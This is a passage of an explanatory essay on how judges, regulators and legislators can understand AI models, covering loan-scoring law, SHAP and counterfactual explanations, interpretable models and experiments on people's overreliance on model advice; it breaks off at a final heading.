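# Explaining AI model behaviour to judges, regulators and legislators

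## What judges, regulators and legislators need to know about an AI system

Courts, government agencies and legislatures increasingly have to make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which are software that performs tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. A judge rules on whether a jury may see a facial recognition match. A banking regulator examines the program that scores a lender's applicants. A legislature considers whether either practice needs a new law. We call all of these people overseers. They must make these decisions without being engineers, so they depend on explanations from developers, lenders or expert witnesses.

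Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, say that judges can understand what they need to about an AI system without learning to code, provided they know which questions to ask. Their guide is a chapter of the scientific evidence manual that the Federal Judicial Center, the US federal courts' education and research agency, distributes to federal judges. But the right question depends on the decision, and an explanation that answers one question can be useless for another.

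### What a trained model is

Most current AI systems are built around a model, which is a mathematical formula, sometimes a very large one, that turns inputs into an output. In a lender's system, the inputs might be an applicant's income, debts and years at the present address, and the output might be a score for the risk of default. Programmers choose the form of the formula, but the numbers that determine how much each input counts, called weights, come from training.

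Suppose a lender has records of 100,000 old loans, including which borrowers repaid. A training program starts with arbitrary weights, computes a score for each loan, compares the scores with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. What the model learns depends heavily on what counts as the right answer. Baker and Hobart recommend training on true outcomes, such as whether the borrower defaulted, rather than on past decisions, such as whether a loan officer approved the loan. A model trained on loan officers' decisions will reproduce their prejudices as well as their skill.

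Engineers hold back some of the records from training and use them to test the model. The error rate is the share of those test cases that the model gets wrong. It counts both false positives (here, people whom the model flags as bad risks but who would have repaid) and false negatives (people whom it passes and who then default). The two errors hurt different parties, and a single overall figure can hide how many there are of each. The figure also comes out too low if some of the test loans were in the training data, and a model that did well on applicants from ten years ago may do worse on this year's.

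Whether anyone can state the model's rule depends mostly on the size and shape of the formula. With three inputs and three weights, people can read the rule directly from the formula, which adds points for income and subtracts points for debts. Such a model is called interpretable. A neural network does similar arithmetic, but far more of it. Each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and passes a signal to the next layer if the sum clears a threshold. The next layer does the same with those signals. By the last layer, the applicant's income has affected the score along thousands of routes, and its effect along any one of them depends on the debts, the address and all the other inputs.

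Developers choose how many layers a deep network has and can print out every weight, but they usually lack a short, true description of what the weights do together. Baker and Hobart write that engineers may be unable to determine which factors affect such a network's output, or even how many layers it has. They are mistaken about the layers, but the difficulty of identifying the factors can cause trouble in court. If a deep network predicts that a defendant will reoffend, they point out, the judge and the lawyers might not know how much race, location or the letter "S" in the defendant's name affected the result.

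### What engineers ask and what overseers ask

*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommenders, starts from Bhatt and colleagues' finding that engineers use explanation tools mainly for debugging and model development. Judges, regulators and legislators instead want to know whether the facts support the ruling, licence or law they have been asked for.

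*On Two XAI Cultures* (2021) describes what different staff wanted from explainable AI (XAI) at a US consumer lender where one author interned for eight months. The engineers wanted explanations to debug and tune the model that approved or denied credit. The compliance staff wanted evidence that the model did not discriminate against protected groups. The lawyers wanted to judge whether it covered every situation that the law covers.

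The paper classes the compliance and legal staff as a non-technical audience, meaning well-educated people who are comfortable with numbers but lack the mathematics that AI experts take for granted. Nearly all had law degrees and none had a degree in science or engineering, but they could draw a bell curve and say what a standard deviation measures. Such readers can follow a non-technical explanation without much teaching, for instance a ranked list of the inputs to a simple model, or a single decision tree. A technical explanation has the rigour that an expert demands. The paper counts the summary charts of SHAP, the best-known method for dividing one output among the inputs, as technical because the staff would have needed extensive instruction to read them. The staff worked instead from simplified versions: a list of the model's inputs, a table of approval rates by group and a set of individual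 applications, some of which human reviewers had decided differently. This evidence comes from one firm, and nobody tested how well the staff understood what they read.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) argues that people who investigate or check AI systems need to know the true reason for a decision, or to understand in general what the system will do. It also argues that they may be the easiest readers to write for because they are so motivated to understand. The second claim is plausible for a compliance officer who deals with the same model every month, but much less so for a judge who will see it at one hearing, or for a juror.

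### Four decisions

Many of the decisions that judges, regulators and legislators make about AI concern whether an output may be used as evidence, whether a decision about a person was lawful, whether a product may be sold, or whether a new rule is needed. The burden of proof, the time available and the expert help available differ across these four questions.

A prosecutor may want to show the jury that software matched the defendant's face to a camera image. In a US trial, the judge decides whether the jury may see the match, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The side offering the match must show the judge that it meets the rules of evidence. The judge may have only a few briefs and a hearing to go on, and most of the expert help comes from witnesses whom the parties pay. Baker and Hobart suggest asking such a witness for the false positive and false negative rates and how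 they relate to the case; a witness who has no credible answer may not be qualified to speak about the system.

Even a known accuracy rate can be misread. Baker and Hobart repeat an FBI figure that its face search was 86% accurate at finding the right person when it could return a list of fifty possible matches. A juror who heard only "86% accurate" might take that for the chance that the defendant is the person on camera, but a successful search of that kind can also return forty-nine wrong people. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) calls for independent tests of the accuracy that developers claim and for judges who know what an output means.

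A decision about a person reaches an overseer by another route. When a bank turns down a loan after a model scores the application, the applicant has to complain to the agency that supervises the bank, or sue, often with only the rejection letter to go on. The lender must give its reasons even if no one has proved it did anything wrong, but an applicant who alleges discrimination generally has to prove it. The agency can send in examiners, while a court relies on what the two sides and their experts present over months or years.

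The maker of a product usually has to supply the proof before the first sale. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved IDx-DR, software that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. An agency like this has scientists on its staff and can ask the maker for more data. In the European Union, the AI Act requires the CE marking, the sign of conformity with EU product rules, for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Their makers must also keep a technical file for the authorities. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes the marking requirement too broadly when it says that an AI model without the marking may not be used in any member state.

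After an accident, the burden of proof shifts to the victim. *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, by Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, considers a victim who sues the manufacturer of a self-driving car. The victim must prove that the car had a defect, such as a failed sensor or training that did not suit the road, and that the defect caused the harm. The court needs to know what happened in the crash, and may also need the whole fleet's failure rate and a record of what the manufacturer told drivers and certifiers beforehand.

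Legislators and agencies that write rules work under the loosest standard of all. A legislature can act on whatever evidence persuades it, though a US agency has to give reasons that a court can review. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on consumer credit, had long let challengers rely on disparate impact, meaning statistics which show that a neutral-looking practice hits one group harder. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the Bureau dropped this method under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in April 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as it had proposed it five months earlier. Two organisations, represented by the National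 Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund, sued on October 29, according to the Center's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

### One refused loan, three kinds of account

An overseer who asks for "an explanation" of the lender's model could receive any of three things, each of which answers a different legal question about a refused loan. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, such as an applicant's score. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs, such as how much income counts across all applications. Validation evidence is test results showing how often the system is right on cases like the one at hand.

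An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, and only a local explanation answers that question. US law gives the lender 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender's reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is a legal version of what researchers call faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, as opposed to how convincing it sounds. A letter that gives low income as the reason when the score depended mainly on the applicant's postcode is convincing but unfaithful. The CFPB also requires the lender to disclose the age of the applicant's car if that was a principal reason, even though the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. If the application passed the scoring stage and a loan officer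 then refused it, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

The lender's duty to give reasons is still narrow. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and need not describe how or why any factor counted. It may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant, factor by factor, either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and these two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same person.

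European law requires more. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive governs explanations of loan decisions, because the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. The directive entitles the consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Górski thinks even this will achieve little if lenders supply only technical output, and he wants them to add a legal justification. In one of his examples, an applicant learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. A counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different, adds that someone aged 50 or younger would have got the loan. Both statements may accurately describe how the model reached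 its decision, and either might help in a discrimination claim, but the applicant cannot become younger and neither statement explains why the bank was entitled to consider age.

Whether the bank may use such a factor is a question about the whole system, so it calls for a global explanation. Under the CFPB's definitions, a statistically sound scoring system may use age, so long as it does not count against applicants of 62 or over, but it may not use race, sex, religion or any other prohibited characteristic as a variable. A list of the model's inputs is enough to check for prohibited variables, but not to rule out proxies, which are permitted inputs that stand in for prohibited ones, as a postcode can for race. To look for proxies, the compliance staff in *On Two XAI Cultures* compared outcomes. In the paper's example table, the model approved about 7.2% of the baseline group and 6.2% of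 one protected group, a ratio of 0.87. The ratio is an estimate, because lenders may not collect information on group membership and the team had to infer it. Since July 2026, when the CFPB's new rule took effect, a gap of this kind no longer supports a disparate-impact claim under the Bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Unless the lawsuit restores such claims, the table no longer answers a legal question, even if the model has not changed.

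Lists of reasons and inputs can't show whether the score predicts default. A lender that wants to use age must validate its system with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically on its own data, for instance by checking how many borrowers in each score band fell behind on payments. If the system fails, it no longer counts as statistically sound for that lender, and the lender may no longer use age as a predictive variable.

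Banks face less regulatory pressure over their models in general. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers validation and monitoring, but RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

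Testing a lending model on the bank's own loans also cannot show whether the people the bank refused, including the applicant who is complaining, would have repaid. The bank only learns whether the people it lent to repaid.

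## How explanations of a single decision are computed and what they show

A lender that uses a complex model usually needs a second program to work out why an applicant got a bad score. The program runs after the model has produced its output, so researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. One kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the score, as SHAP does. Another is the counterfactual explanation. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) report in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that both are now standard wherever banks use complex models. A lender can also avoid needing a second program by choosing an interpretable model.

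A hypothetical model with two inputs can show how these methods work. The inputs are whether the applicant's income is low and whether the applicant has defaulted on a loan before. The model produces a refusal score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.50.

| Applicant | Refusal score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither problem | 0.10 | Approved |
| Low income only | 0.20 | Approved |
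| Past default only | 0.30 | Approved |
| Both problems | 0.70 | Refused |

The applicant with both problems asks how much each of them counted.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

The refused applicant scores 0.60 higher than someone with neither problem. Low income alone accounts for 0.10 of the difference and a past default alone for 0.20. The other 0.30 appears only when both problems are present, so any way of dividing it between them is a convention.

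SHAP takes its convention from a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing winnings among cooperating players. SHAP starts from the applicant with neither problem and adds the refused applicant's characteristics one at a time. If low income comes first, it raises the score by 0.10, and the default then raises it by 0.50. If the default comes first, it adds 0.20, and low income then adds 0.40. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, which is 0.25 for income and 0.35 for the default. This splits equally the 0.30 that appears only when both problems are present.

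For any number of inputs, the share of input i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S and i) − v(S))

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the program's score when it has only the applicant's values for the inputs in S. The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The sum runs over every possible S, and the fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

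In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP and proved that only this formula has three properties. The shares, added to the starting score, give exactly the model's output. A missing input gets a share of zero. And if the model changes so that an input contributes more, whatever the other inputs are, that input's share does not fall. The formula gives a single answer only after somebody has decided what v(S) means, so the proof does not show that every decision has one correct explanation. Deciding what v(S) means is difficult because most models cannot run with an input such as income left blank, so the program has to fill in a value from somewhere.

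The method usually fills in missing inputs with values from a reference group of other people and averages the resulting scores. The simplest approach draws those values from the whole group, as if income had nothing to do with past defaults. Another draws them only from people who match the applicant on the inputs already known. The two approaches can give very different shares. For example, suppose a model ignores income and scores 0.70 for anyone with a past default and 0.10 for everyone else. Half the reference group has both a low income and a past default, and half has neither. For an applicant with both, the first approach assigns 0.30 to the default and 0 to income. The second assigns 0.15 to each, because everyone in this group with a low income also has a past default. A rejection letter based on the second approach could list income as a reason even though the model never used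 it.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore treats a Shapley value as incomplete unless its author states which approach produced it. For data in tables, such as loan applications, the survey recommends reporting the first approach by default and discussing the second when inputs are closely related.

An exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a score for every possible set of inputs. There are about a million sets for 20 inputs and more than a billion for 30. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of the sets and estimates the shares by fitting a simple weighted formula to the results. Because it uses a sample, two runs can give slightly different shares. A faster version, TreeSHAP, calculates the shares exactly for models built from decision trees.

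### Changing the comparison

So far we have compared the refused applicant with somebody who has neither problem. If we instead compare her with a low-income person who never defaulted, income cannot explain any of the difference between their scores, because both have low incomes.

| Comparison person | Income's share | Default's share | Total difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither problem | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
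| Low income, no default | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adequate income, past default | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The model, the applicant and her score are the same in every row, and every row is correct. But someone who saw only the last row might think the default had not mattered. US lenders face a similar choice of comparison group when they pick the reasons for a rejection letter. A judge who receives a list of shares needs to know the comparison group before drawing conclusions from it.

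### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem of dividing the score. The example has two such explanations. The lender would have approved the applicant if her income had been adequate, and also if she had never defaulted. The first table of shares ranked the default above income, but changing either one alone would have reversed the refusal.

The applicant also cannot use the shares to work out how a change would affect the score. Subtracting income's share of 0.25 from the score of 0.70 gives 0.45, but someone with a past default and an adequate income scores 0.30. Sarpong and Commey list this misreading of attributions among the mistakes they found in published papers.

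To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered application that is as close as possible to the real one but gets the opposite decision. Somebody has to define "close". Mathematics cannot settle whether €5,000 more income is a smaller change than two more years at the same address. Practical search programs do not guarantee the closest answer anyway, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

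With realistic data, a single decision can have many counterfactuals. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, used a standard set of German credit records with 20 facts about each applicant. For a common type of complex model, they found more than 100 counterfactuals per person. When they tried a typical applicant's counterfactuals on a second model that had reached the same decision, fewer than half worked. An applicant who follows the bank's advice may therefore be refused again if the bank has since replaced its model. Some counterfactuals also require changes that no applicant can make, such as undoing a past default.

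Still, an examiner with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered application, which is a practical advantage over a list of shares.

### What the numbers describe

The default's share of 0.35 describes the lender's formula. It does not mean that people who have defaulted before are 35 percentage points more likely to default again, or even that they are riskier at all. Specialists also make this mistake. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or a similar method called LIME, and found that about 42.5% treated the results as evidence about the world, such as which smartphone features customers prefer. In their own simulations, where the researchers knew the true relationships, the explanations were often right on average but sometimes badly wrong, even when the model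 predicted well. This happened mainly because inputs were related to each other and because many equally accurate models can rely on different inputs.

Bordt and colleagues trained a model on breast cancer records until it was 96% accurate, then trained the same type of model on the same records with the diagnoses replaced by random labels. The SHAP charts for the two models were hard to tell apart. A tidy chart is therefore no evidence that a model works, and an overseer needs test results to find out whether it does.

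The shares cannot settle a discrimination claim either. Like a list of inputs, a list of shares does not reveal proxies. And if the model uses the applicant's sex but the comparison group for a refused woman contains only women, sex gets a share of zero even if it counts heavily against her.

An analysis can also wrongly conclude that a model uses a particular factor. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it studied COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted its own formula, which included race, to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a formula that includes race can approximate a score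 based only on age and criminal history. Her argument is about how COMPAS computes its scores and does not show that they treat Black and white defendants equally. An overseer can check that only by comparing results across many people.

### When methods disagree

LIME, the other method in Wang and colleagues' review, makes random changes to the application, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. It often ranks the inputs differently from SHAP. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had often encountered such conflicts. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing the loan.

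The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. One test used a neural network trained on seven facts about defendants whom COMPAS had scored. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Disagreement tended to be worse with more inputs and more complex models, which are the models people most need these methods to understand.

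Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey think that many of these conflicts are not real disagreements. The methods make different comparisons, as the three rows of shares above do, so they answer different questions. They advise checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same reference group and treat missing inputs in the same way, and then measuring how much of the difference comes from sampling. Only the difference that remains is a genuine conflict. This seems right, but it doesn't tell a court which question is legally relevant. A judge with two experts and two charts can still ask both experts what they compared with what, and how much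 the numbers change when the program runs again.

The shares in an explanation can also depend on how the engineers recorded the inputs. Patel (2026) found in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that replacing exact ages with age bands changed the share SHAP assigned to age by more than random noise in all six setups. In between 45% and 94% of cases, the shares changed greatly while the decision stayed the same. The order of the inputs hardly changed, though, and the top three stayed the same. A letter listing the main reasons for an applicant's rejection could therefore remain accurate after such a change, but expert testimony that age contributed 40% to a rejection, as in Górski's example, is less reliable.

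### When the explanation comes from an opponent

The party that produces the explanation makes most of these choices. Bordt and colleagues think this matters more than any flaw in a particular method. When engineers debug their own model, or a company builds a skin cancer tool together with the doctors who will use it, everyone wants the most revealing explanation available. A bank that expects a refused applicant to sue does not want that, and it selects the model, the explanation method, the settings and the reference group. Because many combinations are defensible, it can choose an explanation that is hard to contest and still say nothing false. Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated.

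Bordt and colleagues say that an independent examiner would be wasting her time if she tried to solve the problem by checking the bank's explanations. To see whether an explanation matches the model, she has to be able to run the model on her own cases. If she can do that, she can test directly for whatever worries her, for instance by submitting a set of applications and comparing the approval rates for men and women. Access to the source code and training data would let her run more tests and expose crude tricks, but it would not reveal a uniquely correct explanation.

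The argument is convincing for a regulator that can demand access. It helps the refused applicant less, because she can't run the bank's model and has only the letter. Lawmakers could help her by prescribing the method and the comparison group in advance. The comparison would still be a convention, but the bank could no longer choose it after seeing the results. Bordt and colleagues leave open how much an examiner can learn about a system just by submitting test cases.

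Honest explanations can also be uninformative. Günther and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways in which the model might treat other people. They prove that SHAP values rule out nothing if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited size. The values become informative once the recipient knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a known limit on how sharply the score can change when the inputs change slightly. Telling the recipient more about the model, or using a simpler one, would therefore help. Faster computers would not, because the proofs already assume perfectly calculated SHAP values.

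### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should stop explaining black boxes for decisions with serious consequences and use models they can read instead. A black box, in her sense, is a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. Her best-known example of a readable model predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. A learning algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. On the same data they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

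An interpretable model can also give probabilities. In a five-item points table that Rudin reproduces, a 22-year-old with two prior arrests would usually get one point for the arrests and one for age. Two points correspond to a 73.1% chance of arrest within three years of release. A judge can check the addition, see what the table leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and allow for it herself. Rudin notes that COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge and suspects that many judges do not know this. Using many factors also increases the risk of data entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-item form, more than half the forms will contain at least one error.

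A mathematically simple model can still be hard to understand. Porębski observes in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary* that a decision tree, normally easy to read, becomes unreadable with 10,000 branching points. Secrecy can also keep people from understanding a simple model. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS suggests that people could read the model if its owner published it. A court that faces such a system needs the model to be disclosed more than it needs a SHAP explanation.

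Rudin also argues against post-hoc explanations on logical grounds. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that when a result looks odd, engineers may be unable to tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Rudin's argument is strong against explanations that use a simplified copy of the whole model, but weaker against the methods described above. Exact Shapley shares always add up to the real difference in scores, and "with an adequate income, the lender would have approved you" is true in the example. The weakness of these methods is that they reveal little about how the model treats other people.

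The main practical objection to interpretable models is that they may be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP by claiming that complex models often predict best on large modern datasets. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as criminal records or loan applications. Her evidence includes a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An interpretable model that she had helped to develop won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model. She also argues that limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one.

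Her argument is plausible but not guaranteed to hold, and her examples come mostly from her own field. She concedes that interpretability is much harder even to define for images. The question is also commercial. The 20 finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed put accuracy and legal compliance first, and saw a transparent system that lacked either as a liability. But the dispute is easy to settle for a particular lending model by training an interpretable model on the same data and comparing the error rates.

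Rudin proposes two rules that would make companies do so. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker rule would only require the seller to report how well interpretable models perform on the task. The weaker rule looks more useful to a legislator who is unsure whether Rudin is right, because it would produce the missing evidence.

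Other critics accept that post-hoc explanations are imperfect but think they still have value. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to scientific models, which leave things out and still help people understand the world. It adds that interpretable models also simplify reality, and that both kinds of simplification need testing and clear limits. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) also grants that these explanations only approximate what the model does. That may be good enough for a doctor or a scientist, but it might not be accurate enough for a US lender's rejection letter.

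Porębski suggests the standard should depend on the area of law. He would allow only interpretable models in criminal courts, where a mistake can send someone to prison and the accused gets the benefit of any doubt, including doubt about the technology. He thinks civil courts, which usually deal with money and put more weight on speed, might accept a black box with a well-tested explanation, but that no court should use one without any explanation.

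### Explanations in the form of arguments

None of these methods explains why one consideration outweighed another, which is what a lawyer would normally mean by reasons. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* proposes systems that produce arguments for and against an outcome, along with the rules that decide which argument wins. A precedent, for example, becomes one rule in favour of the plaintiff, one in favour of the defendant, and a third that decides between them. In the loan case, the past default would be a reason to refuse, five years of punctual payments since might be a reason to approve, and the applicant could challenge the rule that gave the default more weight.

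This form suits courts and would make the lender's priorities visible. But turning past cases into formal rules is difficult, and if the arguments only accompany a neural network's output, someone still has to show that the network used them. The paper lists testing with real courts as future work.

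## How explanations change lay people's decisions in experiments

An explanation can accurately describe what a model computed and still lead its reader to a worse decision. Researchers can detect this only by giving people the explanation and counting their mistakes. The participants have mostly been members of the public recruited through websites that pay for small online tasks.

### How the experiments work

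Each participant judges a series of cases, such as whether each of a set of students will drop out, based on their records. A model gives advice on every case. The researchers already know the right answers and make sure that some of the advice is wrong. They usually assign participants at random to groups that see either the advice alone or the advice with an explanation, and often add a group that works without the model. If the decisions of the two groups that see advice differ by more than chance would produce, the explanation is the likely cause.

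Some researchers show participants the model's advice straight away, while others ask for an answer first and then let participants change it. The second method takes longer, but it separates people who deferred to the model from people who would have agreed with it anyway.

Overreliance means accepting a model's wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting its correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. They warn against confusing it with trust, an attitude that researchers often measure by questionnaire, or with how often people follow the model's advice.

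Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose a model gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right about 80 of them.

| What participants see or do | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the model | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 60 | 8 | 68 | 72 |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 68 | 16 | 84 | 72 |
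| Advice with an explanation that exposes errors | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |
| Always follow the model | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement from 68 cases to 84, and participants might well report more trust too. But they accept eight more wrong suggestions as well as eight more correct ones, so they make no more right decisions than before, and overreliance doubles from 40% to 80%.

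Accuracy can also mislead, because people who always follow the model get 80 cases right and beat the group that saw only the advice, without checking anything. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found this problem in earlier studies that had seemed to favour explanations (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020). In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help from a model, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made those participants follow the model more often would have raised their scores.

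### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the model's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME had identified as most important. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that a researcher had written. Participants who judged reviews earned an extra bonus only if they did better than the model.

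On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the table.

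The book reviews were a partial exception. When the model was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the model's confidence. Most people could get these reviews right on their own, and participants learned after every answer whether they were right. The researchers suspect that the model's obvious errors made participants more sceptical.

The researchers tried to improve the explanations in two ways, but neither solved the problem. They replaced LIME's highlights with ones a person had chosen, and they added evidence for the opposite answer whenever the model was unsure. Seeing evidence for both sides made people less willing to follow doubtful advice, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

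Participants nevertheless liked the version that combined both changes. On the logic questions, 63% of those who saw it rated the model's assistance as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence figure. A developer who reports that users find its explanations helpful has therefore not shown that the explanations improve users' decisions.

### Readable models and missed errors

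Rudin's answer to doubtful explanations is to use models that people can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how people use such a model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw its formula, which added a set amount for each bathroom and each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave nearly always the same predictions, so that they could attribute differences in people's responses to the presentation.

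In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, even though following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers had also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because its formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

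The researchers suspected that people focused on the formula and did not notice that the apartment was odd. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula did no worse than the others. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. So a simple change to the screen or the procedure can prevent the harm.

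These results do not refute Rudin. The researchers could design the misleading three-bathroom case because they had read the formula and seen how much it added for a bathroom. A regulator with a month to look for weaknesses in a lender's points table is in a similar position, but an official who has to get through forty applications in a morning is more like the participants.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

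In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that earlier results were disappointing because people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so it made sense to skip the check.

In five studies, 731 people had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated model recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the recommended route, drawn on the maze. When the model was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

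The drawn route reduced overreliance in large mazes, with 50 squares on each side, but not in small and medium ones, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. A written version of the route ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because it was so tedious to follow. When the drawn line turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent also reduced overreliance.

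How far this applies to other explanations depends on what the reader can check. Anyone can see that a line goes through a wall, but readers can't check a list of SHAP shares in the same way, because the shares describe only the model's formula. A refused applicant whose list includes a past default can check whether the default happened. That would expose an error in the records, but not an error in the weight the model gives the default.

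Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications with no model, with the model's advice alone, or with advice and one of four kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy but feature-based ones, which include SHAP, did not, even though participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand. This favours counterfactuals and is another reason not to judge explanations by how clear people find them. However, counterfactuals increased reliance on the model when it was right, so the result is weaker evidence about whether they help people catch its errors.

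### Whether people read the explanation

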